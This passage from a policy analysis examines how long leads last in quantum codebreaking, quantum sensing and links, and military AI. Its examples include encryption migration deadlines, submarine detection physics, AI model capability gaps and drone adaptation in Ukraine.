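Besides reading stored messages and current ones that still used the old encryption, the owner could forge digital signatures that rivals' computers still trusted.

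Reading stored traffic would be slow. Most web connections now create a new key for each session and then discard it, so breaking one key opens only one conversation. The 26,000-atom machine could open about 36 conversations a year, while an intelligence agency may have recorded billions. Its owner would have to choose targets carefully, using records of who had contacted whom and when. Some older systems protect many sessions with a single long-lived RSA key, and breaking that key would open every recorded session it protected.

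A machine that takes 20 minutes per key would be far more useful against current traffic, but it could decrypt only about 70 new sessions a day. A rich state could build more machines. The size of its advantage would then depend on how many it could afford and run, and being first would matter less.

Forging signatures could do more immediate damage than reading encrypted messages. According to Babbush and colleagues, elliptic-curve signatures protect software and firmware updates, the secure start-up of computers, electronic passports and remote access to cloud systems, among other things. An attacker who worked out a software supplier's signing key could send malicious code that its customers' computers would accept as genuine. Since suppliers often keep such keys for years, even a slow quantum computer would be fast enough. The same attack on a military network could disable equipment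 at the start of a war.

The victim can stop forgery by making its computers reject the old signatures. It can also stop a rival from reading new messages by changing how its computers agree on keys. Neither step protects messages the rival has already collected.

### Secrets that outlive the change

A recording of an encrypted conversation contains the scrambled messages and the public-key exchange that set up their secret key. A quantum computer that breaks the exchange can recover the key and decrypt the messages. Adopting better encryption later doesn't protect the recording. The sender can only make its contents less useful, for instance by changing passwords or war plans, but can't change an agent's past or a weapon design already in service.

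The United States and Britain did something similar without a quantum computer. In a project called Venona, they collected encrypted Soviet messages during the 1940s and worked on them until 1980. Soviet clerks had reused some keys meant to be used only once, which made part of the traffic readable. The decrypted messages helped to identify Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed atomic secrets to Moscow. The Soviet Union learned of the project in the late 1940s and changed its practices, but the United States and Britain could still work on the messages they had already collected.

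There is less evidence that states are now storing encrypted traffic to read later with a quantum computer, as Federici says China is. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), the encryption order of 22 June, describes this only as a risk. Heffernan reports that in October 2026 Europol, the European Union's police agency, found no clear evidence of systematic exploitation at scale, but added that thieves who had taken encrypted data in the past might still hold it. Spies have always kept intercepted messages they couldn't read, so it would be surprising if none were doing so now.

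The mathematician Michele Mosca, of the University of Waterloo, devised a simple test of whether a change of encryption will come too late. Let *x* be the number of years a secret must last, *y* the number of years the change will take, and *z* the number of years until a code-breaking quantum computer exists. Some secrets will be exposed if

*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose a government has secrets that must last 25 years and needs 9 years to replace its encryption, but a quantum computer that can break its current encryption will arrive in 7. If the government started in 2026, the computer would arrive in 2033 and the replacement would be finished in 2035. A message sent just before then would have to stay secret until 2060. Some secrets would therefore be exposed during the 27 years from 2033 to 2060, though no single message would be exposed for more than 25 of those years.

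| Years the secret must last (*x*) | Years the change takes (*y*) | Years until the machine (*z*) | Years during which some secrets are exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9 | 7 | 27 |
| 25 | 4 | 7 | 22 |
| 25 | 0 | 7 | 18 |
| 2 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | None |

Even if the government changed all its encryption overnight, a message recorded yesterday would still be exposed for 18 years, because it must stay secret until 2051. To avoid any exposure, the government would have had to finish the change by 2008. But secrets that matter for only two years, such as most troop movements, are safe if the change takes four years.

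The test doesn't measure how much harm a disclosure would do, or whether anyone recorded the message. It also assumes that the date of the machine's arrival is known, although its owner would probably try to hide it. A cautious government would therefore choose a low value for *z*. Gidney doesn't expect a large enough machine by 2030, but he supports proposed US limits on old encryption after that year because, in his words, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow".

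### Defence shrinks the prize

How long the first owner can read a rival's current messages depends more on when the rival changes its encryption than on when it builds its own quantum computer. Suppose an American code-breaking machine starts working in 2033 and a Chinese one in 2036. If China finishes changing its encryption in 2035, the United States can read some current Chinese traffic for two years. If China finishes in 2030, the United States can read almost none. If China still uses the old encryption in 2040, the United States can keep reading after 2036, because China's own quantum computer doesn't protect its messages.

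If the United States had a code-breaking quantum computer in 2033 and China had one in 2036, American analysts could read old Chinese messages three years before Chinese analysts could read old American ones. That could matter a great deal in a crisis during those years. But China would eventually decrypt the American traffic it had recorded, learning the same kind of secrets and the name of any American agent mentioned there.

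The "Quantum First" argument is therefore strongest against a rival that is slow to change its encryption. A lead in building the machine can also shrink as researchers publish better algorithms and error correction, which have already lowered estimates of how large the machine must be. Each improvement lets the follower succeed with a smaller machine than the leader was planning. The leader can use the same improvements to break more keys, but building a machine as large as the older estimates required won't delay the follower for long.

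Those who expect a lasting lead think the move to quantum-resistant cryptography will be slow. They can reply that the last systems to change may be the most valuable, and that an enemy needs only one forgotten supplier to enter a network. This is a strong argument about digital signatures and neglected systems. It is weaker for reading encrypted traffic, because governments can protect their most sensitive links first, as the new American deadlines require.

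A hidden flaw in the post-quantum methods would weaken the defence more. A lattice-based standard might have a weakness that a quantum computer, or even an ordinary one, could exploit. SIKE's failure shows that mathematicians can miss such flaws for years. But owning the first quantum computer wouldn't make a country the only one able to find such a flaw, since these attacks begin with new mathematics. Using different types of post-quantum method in different systems would limit the damage.

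### How far the change has got

The US standards agency, NIST, released its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, according to TechRadar's *Breaking encryption with quantum computers may be easier than we thought*. One covers key agreement and two cover signatures. Developers can now add them to software without designing their own encryption, but organisations must still find everywhere they use the old encryption, which is often hidden inside products they bought.

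The order of 22 June 2026 gives federal agencies until 31 December 2030 to change how their most valuable and sensitive systems agree on keys, and until 31 December 2031 to change their signatures. The Hacker News (2026) notes that these deadlines are four to five years earlier than the government's previous target of 2035. Putting keys first is sensible because an adversary can record traffic now and read it once the machine exists, whereas a forged signature is useful only if someone still accepts it by then. The law firm Pillsbury expects purchasing rules to impose binding obligations, tied to the 2030 date, on companies that sell to the government.

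The NSA sets a separate timetable for national security systems. Under its December 2024 guidance, new equipment for these systems must support the new algorithms from January 2027. By the end of 2030, agencies must phase out equipment that can't support them, and by the end of 2031, they must use the new algorithms. The guidance allows exceptions at each stage.

America's allies have chosen similar dates. Australia's signals intelligence agency urges organisations to finish switching to quantum-resistant encryption by 2030, according to ScienceAlert's *Quantum Computers Could Break Encryption Far Sooner Than We Realized*. In 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre asked organisations to switch their highest-priority systems by 2031 and everything else by 2035. A European Union roadmap from the same year asks members to protect high-risk uses by the end of 2030. Allies that share secrets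 all need to meet these dates, because a rival can look for American plans in any ally's communications.

China is choosing its own post-quantum encryption algorithms. A Chinese standards institute invited proposals from around the world in February 2025, about eight years after NIST made a similar call. If the late start delays China's switch to the new algorithms, an American machine could read Chinese traffic for longer than a Chinese machine could read American traffic. But the American standards are public, so Chinese engineers can study and reuse the ideas behind them. China can also protect some links with its quantum communication network, although the value of that network is disputed.

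Weapons on both sides may take longer than office computers to switch to quantum-resistant cryptography. Armed forces keep aircraft, ships and satellites for decades, and often have to retest the whole system after changing a component. Some devices check software updates against a public key permanently fixed in a chip, so engineers would have to replace the chip, which is difficult on a satellite in orbit.

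The new signatures are also bigger. The NSA's chosen type takes up 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for the elliptic-curve signature it replaces. This makes little difference on a fibre-optic cable, but it can be a problem on a slow radio link to a submarine or drone.

Not every old weapon is exposed, however. Many military radios use only symmetric keys that personnel load by hand before a mission, and Shor's algorithm can't break those. The weak points are more likely to be the networks that distribute keys, the software updates, and the contractors' computers that hold designs and maintenance records.

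### What Enigma can and cannot tell

The best-known case of a long code-breaking lead is the Allied reading of Enigma, the machine that German forces used to encrypt radio messages before and during the Second World War. Polish mathematicians led by Marian Rejewski first worked out its wiring in 1932. They gave their methods to Britain and France in July 1939, and British code-breakers at Bletchley Park built on them. The Allies read a large amount of German traffic until the war ended in 1945.

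Allied code-breakers repeatedly lost access to Enigma messages. German operators changed the settings every day, so the code-breakers had to find them again each time. In February 1942 the German navy gave its Atlantic submarines a new version with a fourth rotor, and Bletchley Park couldn't read their messages for about ten months. It regained access only after British sailors took code documents from a sinking submarine. German commanders suspected leaks several times, but their investigators kept concluding that the encryption was sound and blamed spies or radar. The Allied lead lasted because Germany changed Enigma in small steps and never replaced it.

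The Germans were also reading Allied codes, and for much of 1942 and early 1943 they could decrypt many of the messages that directed Atlantic convoys. Britain's lead in codebreaking did not protect the convoys, but decrypted Enigma messages helped the British discover that their own code had been broken. They introduced a replacement in June 1943.

Using the intelligence could reveal that the Allies had broken the code, so they limited how they used it. In the Mediterranean, the British often sent an aircraft to fly over a supply convoy they already knew about, so that the crews would think the aircraft had led to the attack that followed. Only a few commanders could see the decrypted messages. Knowing the enemy's plans also did not guarantee success. The British knew a good deal about Germany's airborne invasion of Crete in May 1941 and still lost the island.

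Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley Park and later led the official history of British intelligence in the Second World War, thought code-breaking had shortened the war by at least two years. Nobody can test that estimate, but the advantage was clearly large. However, Britain was already at war, when a week's warning could save a convoy. In peacetime the same kind of intelligence would help a government negotiate or catch spies, and it could lose much of its value before a war began.

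When Bletchley Park was reading Germany's messages, Germany didn't know that its encryption was breakable. Governments have known since 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could break RSA. They can replace the vulnerable encryption without first detecting a secret machine, and many have already set dates for doing so. The first owner of such a computer would keep a lead as long as the Allies' only if a rival ignored the public warning or found the change too difficult.

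Secrecy would still have drawbacks for the owner. The owner could read messages secretly for years, but a forged software update would leave evidence for investigators, so it might save forgery for a war. It would also have to decide how strongly to warn its own banks, hospitals and power companies. A sudden demand that they change their encryption immediately would help protect them from the next country to build a machine, but rivals could also infer from it that the first one was already working.

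## What quantum sensors, links and simulation would add

Aircraft, ships and drones have already carried quantum sensors in trials, while nobody has yet built a quantum computer that can break codes. Enemies can already jam or imitate the weak signals from navigation satellites, and most of these sensors address that problem. TechRadar's *Quantum sensors just survived GPS-denied tests across three military systems* reports roughly 978,000 jamming events worldwide in the first quarter of 2026.

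### Navigating without satellites

The usual backup is an inertial navigation system, which measures acceleration and rotation to work out how far a vehicle has moved from a known starting point. Nobody can jam it, but its errors build up. Over a few minutes, a constant accelerometer error *b* puts the calculated position off by ½*bt*² after time *t*. An error of one ten-thousandth of normal gravity adds up to about 175 metres in ten minutes.

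An atom interferometer should drift less because it has no spring or weight that slowly goes out of adjustment. With three laser pulses a time *T* apart, an acceleration *a* shifts its pattern by *kaT*², where *k* depends on the laser's wavelength. But British flight trials in 2024 tested only parts of a future quantum inertial system, including a way to produce ultracold atoms on board, according to Computer Weekly's *UK hails first test of quantum aircraft navigation*.

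Atomic clocks are further along. Radars and radios need a shared, exact time to work together, and most get it from satellites. An atomic clock on board can keep that time without satellites, though it can't tell a ship where it is. *Portable laser-cooled ytterbium beam clock based on an ultra-narrow optical transition* (Offer, Klantsataya and colleagues, 2026) describes a clock that ran without interruption for several days at sea on a vessel provided by the Royal Australian Navy. The clock weighs about 150 kilograms. The team could measure its stability over only a few minutes because they had no steadier clock to compare it with. In a British trial, Saab, Aquark Technologies and the Royal Navy used quantum clocks to keep several radars working as one network without satellites.

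A vehicle can use a map of the Earth's natural magnetic field to correct an error in its estimated position, which clocks and inertial sensors cannot correct. Rocks in the crust add variations of 10 to 100 nanotesla, over a few kilometres, to a main field of 25,000 to 65,000 nanotesla. A quantum magnetometer measures the field by using light to detect how atoms wobble in it, and software finds the place on the map that best fits the readings. The software also has to subtract the vehicle's own magnetism, which can be 100 to 1,000 times as strong as the variations on the map.

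Q-CTRL, an Australian quantum company, has published the most detailed results. *Quantum-assured magnetic navigation achieves positioning accuracy better than a strategic-grade INS* (Muradoğlu, Johnsson and colleagues, 2025) reports flights and road trips that used magnetic maps to navigate. *GNSS-free quantum gravity-aided navigation and fine-scale marine surveying* (Everitt, White and colleagues, 2026) reports a voyage in the Coral Sea that used a gravity map in a similar way.

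| Trial | Distance | Final error with the map | Final error without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft at 3,600 feet, using airspeed | 365 km | 515 m | 19.3 km |
| Aircraft at 3,600 feet, using full velocity data | 365 km | 22 m | 319 m |
| Aircraft at 16,000 to 18,000 feet, using airspeed | 580 km | 2 km | 40 km |
| Van | 18 km | 180 m | 1.2 km |
| Ship, using gravity | 83 km | 4.1 km | 26 km |

The 515-metre result is a better guide than the most impressive one, 22 metres, because an aircraft without satellite navigation would normally have only its airspeed sensor. That accuracy is enough to bring an aircraft home, but not to guide a bomb onto a building.

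The ship's error stayed at about one nautical mile (1.85 kilometres) for the first 70 kilometres and then more than doubled. TechRadar's report that it stayed within a nautical mile for the whole mission is wrong. The US Navy had done something similar with ordinary gravity instruments, which the submarine USS Memphis used in 1998 and 1999 to correct its navigation during a four-day run. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the best ordinary gravimeters still perform better than theirs in surveys. Their sensor's main attraction is its low drift. In a 56-hour test on land, its reading ended up about 70 times as stable as that of the ordinary accelerometer inside it.

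The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and Honeywell have flown a magnetic navigation system over the Pacific for 4 hours and 23 minutes without GPS. Airforce Technology's *US DIU quantum sensing flight test advances GPS-free aircraft navigation* reports that it was 89 per cent more accurate than older backups, but gives no error in metres. If a backup was off by 10 kilometres, for example, the new system would still have been off by 1.1 kilometres.

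A lead in the sensors themselves would probably be short. Northrop Grumman has already flown a magnetic navigation system made by another American company, SandboxAQ, on its Lumberjack attack drone, which New Atlas' *Quantum compass takes flight on Northrop's Lumberjack drone* prices at $75,000 to $100,000 without the new equipment. SandboxAQ says that linking its software to the drone took less than an hour, although Chip.pl's *Po raz pierwszy pole magnetyczne Ziemi pokierowało drona bojowego na cel* (2026) notes that the company has not published the system's accuracy. An unnamed US service plans to test several of these drones together, according to Shephard's *US military plans multi-UAV trials with Northrop Grumman quantum-navigated Lumberjack*. Researchers elsewhere can work on the method without an aircraft. *Belief-Driven Quantum Magnetometer Control for GPS-Denied Navigation* (2026)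 uses published data from flights near Ottawa.

Maps may give a longer lead than sensors. Public magnetic maps of the world show detail only down to about 3 kilometres and cover the oceans poorly, and Krelina expects states with good surveys of remote regions to have an advantage. A rival would need ships, aircraft and time to make its own survey, unless it stole the map. But navigation is useful even without a lead, because a force that can navigate despite jamming keeps that ability when its enemy gains it too.

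### Could quantum sensors expose submarines?

Federici lists submarines among the targets that quantum sensors could help armed forces detect. Krelina rejects the most dramatic version of this claim, that satellites with quantum magnetometers or gravity sensors will be able to find submarines carrying nuclear missiles anywhere in the oceans. Krelina calls it a "recurring narrative" and says that sensors in orbit will have neither the sensitivity nor the resolution.

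Distance is the main obstacle to detecting a submarine by its magnetic field. From far enough away, the steel hull acts like a small bar magnet, whose field weakens with the cube of the distance, so doubling the distance cuts the signal to an eighth. If a submarine adds 10 nanotesla to the Earth's field at 200 metres, it adds only 1.25 nanotesla at 400 metres.

| Distance from the submarine | Added field, in nanotesla |
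|---|---|
| 200 m | 10 |
| 1 km | 0.08 |
| 10 km | 0.00008 |
| 400 km, a low satellite orbit | 0.000000001 |

By the same rule, a sensor 1,000 times as sensitive can detect the submarine only ten times as far away. Krelina's figures fit this pattern. Conventional magnetometers have a range of several hundred metres and the best superconducting ones a few kilometres, while quantum magnetometers could reach up to about 10 kilometres in ideal conditions, according to theoretical models.

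Noise makes detection much harder in real conditions. With no other magnetic fields around, the magnetometers that Q-CTRL flew could register roughly the submarine's signal at 10 kilometres in this example after one second of measurement. But currents in the upper atmosphere change the Earth's field by about 100 nanotesla over a day, more than a million times the strength of that signal. Rocks, waves and the aircraft carrying the sensor add their own fields. Subtracting the readings of two nearby sensors removes much of the noise they share, but also most of the submarine's signal, and the remaining signal weakens with the fourth power of the distance.

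Detecting a submarine with gravity sensors is even harder. A submerged submarine weighs the same as the water it displaces, so from a distance their gravitational effects almost cancel. Even without this cancellation, a 20,000-tonne submarine 1 kilometre away would change gravity by only about 0.00013 milligal. Everitt and colleagues' repeated runs at sea differed by an average of 0.16 milligal, about 1,200 times as much.

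Sensors near the surface could still be useful in small areas. In April 2025, Chinese researchers demonstrated a drone-mounted magnetometer that could help find submarines in coastal waters. At the ideal range of 10 kilometres, three sensors could cover a strait 60 kilometres wide, but at 1 kilometre it would take 30. The South China Sea covers about 3.5 million square kilometres, so monitoring all of it would take at least 11,000 sensors at the ideal range and more than a million at 1 kilometre. Submarines can also release decoys that imitate them, and better quantum navigation would let submarines stay deep longer between satellite fixes.

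Similar claims about stealth aircraft rest on quantum radar, which would send out entangled particles and detect their reflections. Krelina judges it largely impractical at radio frequencies with current technology. Quantum radio receivers are more promising because they only receive signals. They use lasers to make atoms highly sensitive to radio waves, and two such sensors a few centimetres apart can measure a signal's direction. Ordinary antennas must be much further apart, so the quantum version could fit on a small drone, although most prototypes are still ground-based.

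### If the oceans did become transparent

A country that could track all of its enemy's missile submarines might hope to destroy them before they could strike back. Britain would be the most exposed nuclear power, since it keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines and usually has only one or two at sea. The United States would be less exposed because it also has land-based missiles and bombers.

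To disarm a country, an attacker would have to find all its submarines, follow them continuously and sink them at nearly the same moment. If the attacker had a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of four submarines, and the attempts were independent, the chance of destroying all four would be only 66 per cent. One surviving American submarine can carry 20 missiles.

A government that feared such an attack would respond, and some of its likely responses are dangerous. It might plan to launch its missiles on the first warning, before it could be sure the warning was genuine, or let submarine captains fire without an order from the capital. In a crisis, it might attack first because it expected to lose its weapons. It could also respond more safely by deploying more decoys, reducing magnetic signatures or putting mobile missiles on land. The first country with such sensors would therefore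 have an advantage only until its rival adapted, which would take years if the rival had to build new missiles. That period would be very dangerous, but given present physics, this situation is unlikely to arise.

### Quantum links and China's lead

The original scheme for quantum key distribution, from 1984, works like this:

1. The sender gives each particle of light a polarisation that stands for 0 or 1, switching at random between two settings, upright and diagonal.
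2. The receiver measures each particle, also picking a setting at random. The matching setting gives the correct bit, and the other gives a random one.
3. The two parties announce their settings, but not their bits, and discard the half or so where the settings differed.
4. They compare a sample of the remaining bits. If these agree, they use the rest to make a key.

An eavesdropper who measures every particle and sends on a replacement will pick the wrong setting half the time. A wrong setting gives the receiver the wrong bit half the time, so about a quarter of the sampled bits will differ from the sender's. The chance that a sample of 50 bits shows no error is less than one in a million.

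Distance is a problem here too. Good optical fibre loses about 99 per cent of the particles of light over 100 kilometres, and 99 per cent of the remainder over the next 100. Ordinary amplifiers can't help, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. China's 2,000-kilometre line between Beijing and Shanghai therefore needs 32 relay stations, which can expose its keys. China has also sent keys from its Micius satellite, launched in 2016, because light weakens far less in empty space than in fibre. In September 2017 scientists in Beijing and Vienna used such keys to protect a video conference.

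According to Federici, the NSA objects to quantum key distribution because of limits in the technology and in the equipment needed to use it widely. The two parties need special hardware and a direct optical link, which a moving tank or a submerged submarine can't easily have. They also need another way to prove who they are, or an impostor could sit between them and agree on a separate key with each. An enemy who can't read the key can still stop communication by disturbing the light. Post-quantum cryptography avoids most of these problems because it works over existing networks, although its mathematics remains unproven.

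Krelina regards post-quantum cryptography as the basic protection for everyone and quantum key distribution as a possible extra layer on the most sensitive links. The European Union is building a quantum key distribution network for its member governments.

China leads in quantum links, but they mainly protect its own messages and don't help it read anyone else's. The lead would matter most if someone broke the mathematics behind new encryption, because some of China's links wouldn't depend on it. The United States could build similar links with money and fibre, though it would take time. Demand for the equipment looks weak, since QuantumCTek, the main Chinese supplier, has yet to make consistent profits.

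### What a general-purpose quantum computer could do

Ferrazzini (2025), in *Quantum, Diplomacy, and Geopolitics*, expects that quantum computers will eventually solve planning problems that ordinary supercomputers can't, though not before 2030. He expects the military uses to include logistics and strategic simulation. He consults for the industry, and such hopes go well beyond what researchers have proved.

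| Use | Best-established speed-up | What remains a hope |
|---|---|---|
| Logistics | From *n* steps to about √*n*, compared with trying every plan | Beating good planning software |
| Wargaming | From *n* simulated battles to about √*n* for the same precision | Predicting an enemy's decisions |
| Machine learning | Large for a few specially constructed problems | Faster learning from real military data |
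| Materials | Exponential over known methods for following how a quantum system changes | Better armour, batteries or stealth coatings |

In logistics, the speed-up would help only in very long searches. Suppose an ordinary processor checks a plan in a microsecond, while a quantum computer needs a second because error correction slows it down. The quantum computer catches up only when there are a trillion plans to check, which takes both machines about 12 days. Against a thousand ordinary processors, it catches up after 32 years. Planners' software also uses the structure of routes and timetables to find a very good plan quickly, without trying every one.

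Wargaming has a similar problem. An ordinary computer might simulate a battle 10,000 times to estimate the odds of winning to within about one percentage point, while a quantum algorithm would need the equivalent of about 100 runs. But each quantum run would be much slower, and neither method would correct a wrong assumption about what the enemy will do.

Machine learning depends on large amounts of data, and many proposed quantum methods assume that the data is already in superposition. Putting it there can take as long as doing the calculation on an ordinary computer. Some apparent quantum advantages have also disappeared. In 2018 Ewin Tang found a recommendation algorithm for ordinary computers that removed the exponential advantage of a well-known quantum one.

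Materials are the strongest case, but finding a material's most stable state can be hard even for a quantum computer. Someone must then make the material in quantity and test it. If making it is harder than designing it, as with stealth aircraft, the first country could stay ahead for years. If the recipe is enough to reproduce it, a rival could catch up by stealing a file or analysing a captured sample.

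## How long does a lead in military AI last?

Rivals usually match a new AI model within months. In a war, the advantage depends more on how quickly each side deploys a model and how quickly the enemy learns to counter it.

### The gap between models

Researchers measure the lead by comparing American models with Chinese ones, or open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. The two comparisons overlap because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

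Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch combines many tests into a single score for each model. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the last date when the best closed model was not clearly better.

This method favours the follower, because it counts an open-weight model as level if it scores higher in just 5 per cent of the recalculations that Epoch uses to represent uncertainty. Requiring a higher score outright raises the lag to six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

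Even six months may be too low. Epoch notes that developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more heavily to public tests, and that the leading closed laboratories don't always release their best models. Estimates of the gap also depend heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, about two months behind the American frontier, but the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), found it was about eight months behind. The model scored 90 per cent on a public set of hard science questions, against 96 for GPT-5.5, but 44 per cent against 78 on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language.

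An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But private tests may overstate it, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse.

Of the AI skills that outsiders have measured, cyber operations are the closest to a military one. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that two Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the models attempted 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released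 five months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by more than seven months on that test, because it did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been among the best even when it was new.

AISI ran only a few simulated networks, and none had defenders. The comparison also leaves out closed models released after February 2026, including two American models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has seen.

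China's next strong model did not match that jump. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the same network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models with their safeguards switched off. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models turned about 20 of them into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, while Kimi K3 did this with none. In October, a summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

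Press coverage of Kimi K3 gave a very different impression. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, reported that Kimi K3 practically equalled Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the price. In Businessweek's test, seven models each built a website for an imaginary coffee shop. Most of the sites worked perfectly, and the one built by Kimi K3 cost $11.91, compared with $48.99 for Anthropic's.

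A lead no longer matters for tasks that most models can complete, although those tasks can't be used to identify the best model. A headquarters translating documents or summarising reports may gain little from using the best model instead of a cheaper Chinese one, but the difference is still large for breaking into a well-protected network.

### Why fielding time matters more

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Suppose a leading state has a new model in month 0 and needs 18 months to connect it to sensors and classified networks, test it, buy hardware and train users. If its rival has an equally good model in month 7 but needs only six months to field it, the rival's system enters service in month 13, five months before the leader's.

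The follower fields its model first whenever the difference in fielding times is greater than the lag between the models. Here the difference is 12 months and the lag is seven.

| Lag between models | Leader's fielding time | Follower's fielding time | First in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 18 months | 6 months | Follower, by 5 months |
| 14 months | 18 months | 6 months | Leader, by 2 months |
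| 7 months | 12 months | 6 months | Leader, by 1 month |
| 7 months | 1 month | 6 months | Leader, by 12 months |

Doubling the lead in models gains the leader seven months, while cutting its fielding time from 18 months to one gains it 17. The last row shows roughly what the Pentagon would achieve if it met its goal of deploying new models within 30 days of release, and if deploying a model were enough to use it well.

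Slow fielding is an even greater disadvantage when models keep improving. Suppose that each state starts fielding its latest model as soon as it has finished fielding the previous one. The leader's system is then 18 months behind its own laboratories when it enters service and 36 months behind when it is replaced, an average of 27. The follower's system is between 13 and 19 months behind the leader's laboratories, an average of 16, so the follower would usually have the better system in service despite having worse laboratories.

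Nobody outside China knows whether its armed forces adopt AI faster than American ones. According to adoption-capacity theory, the answer should depend on how much reorganisation each use of AI requires. In the Chatham House paper *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, Bego (2026) separates the race to build the most advanced AI from the races to spread it through an economy and to find uses for it. She expects China and smaller countries to do better in the last two. But she also says that burdensome procurement and competition from commercial investors commonly hinder armed forces trying to buy from technology companies.

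### Adaptation in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows how long an advantage lasts when both sides stand to lose by adapting slowly. AI has played only a small part in the war, mainly as a way to counter jamming. Paul Scharre told Rodriguez in October 2025 that people still remotely controlled most of the tens of thousands of drones at the front, and that the drones did not work together.

Satellite-guided weapons soon lost their advantage in Ukraine. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that Excalibur artillery shells hit their targets about 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used them. Six weeks later, after Russian forces had adjusted their jammers, the rate was 6 per cent. He thought a new weapon in this war performed at its best for about two weeks before countermeasures appeared.

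From 2023 Russia and Ukraine relied increasingly on small drones that a pilot steers through video goggles. Jammers disrupt the radio link, so pilots change frequency, which works until the enemy finds the new one. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, reported in February 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's drones of this type failed to reach their targets. Small drones still caused 60 to 70 per cent of Russia's equipment losses, because they were cheap enough to use in huge numbers.

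Software can remove the need for a radio link in the last part of a drone's flight. The pilot marks a target while the video still works, and the drone then follows the image by itself. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington estimated in March 2025 that this raised the success rate from 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. At those rates, the average number of drones needed for a hit falls from between five and ten to fewer than two. These are estimates from the field, where the best crews may also get the new software first, so some of the improvement may come from their skill.

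Russia found another way around jamming that didn't need AI. In 2024 it began using drones that unroll a thin optical fibre behind them and receive commands through it. Ukraine had its own by early 2025. Jammers can't affect these drones, so both armies put up nets over roads and gave soldiers shotguns. Although the fibre limits a drone's range and can snag or break, it reduced the benefit of being ahead in AI guidance.

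Russia did not stay far behind in AI targeting for drones either. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that used AI to find targets. Its computer was a small Nvidia module on a Chinese-made board.

Ukraine's advantage at sea lasted longer. It attacked the Russian fleet at Sevastopol with explosive drone boats in October 2022, and within about a year Russia had moved many of its main warships to a port further east. Scharre estimates that Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on boats that sank or damaged several ships worth hundreds of millions. A navy can't redesign its ships as quickly as a jammer crew can change its settings, which can take only an afternoon. How long a lead lasts in combat therefore depends partly on how quickly the victim can replace whatever the new weapon threatens.

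None of these advantages produced a breakthrough on land. Drones let each side see the other gathering troops for an assault, and Scharre thinks this has helped to keep the front static. An army with slightly better drones can inflict heavier losses on an attacking enemy and still be unable to advance.

### How the lessons spread

Countries that have done little or none of the fighting in Ukraine are also learning from the war. Iran's Shahed attack drones appeared over Ukraine in September 2022, and Russia then built its own versions and made them harder to jam. North Korean troops met Ukrainian drones when they fought in Russia's Kursk region from late 2024. In June 2025 the head of Ukrainian military intelligence, Kyrylo Budanov, said Russia was helping North Korea make Shahed-type drones. US officials told Reuters in April 2025 that Chinese officers had been behind Russian lines, with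 Beijing's approval, to study tactics.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, write that these four countries have a working network for exchanging military knowledge. They argue that war zones, unlike published software, can pass on practical knowledge of how to use a system in real conditions and get around countermeasures.

Their clearest example of drone skills spreading comes from outside the network. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023. Ukrainian investigators later looked into reports that people linked to cartels had joined Ukraine's International Legion to get drone training. Most of the growth came before those reports, so training in Ukraine can't explain most of it. Kempkey and her co-authors add that human skill, not knowledge of AI, has spread this way so far.

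Militaries learn more slowly from a distance than at the front. Almost three years passed between the first Shaheds over Ukraine and Budanov's statement about North Korea, while front-line units respond within weeks. Some lessons also don't apply elsewhere. Chinese officers can learn from Russia how to hide an artillery battery from drones, but small drones with a range of 20 kilometres can't cross the Taiwan Strait.

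### Chips and copying

Controls on advanced chips are the main American policy for making the lead in models last. Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, thinks they target China's real weakness. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* finds that none of China's supposed advantages makes up for a shortage of chips and memory. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and more power doesn't help AI without chips. China's supposed advantage in talent is also limited, since 87 of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025.

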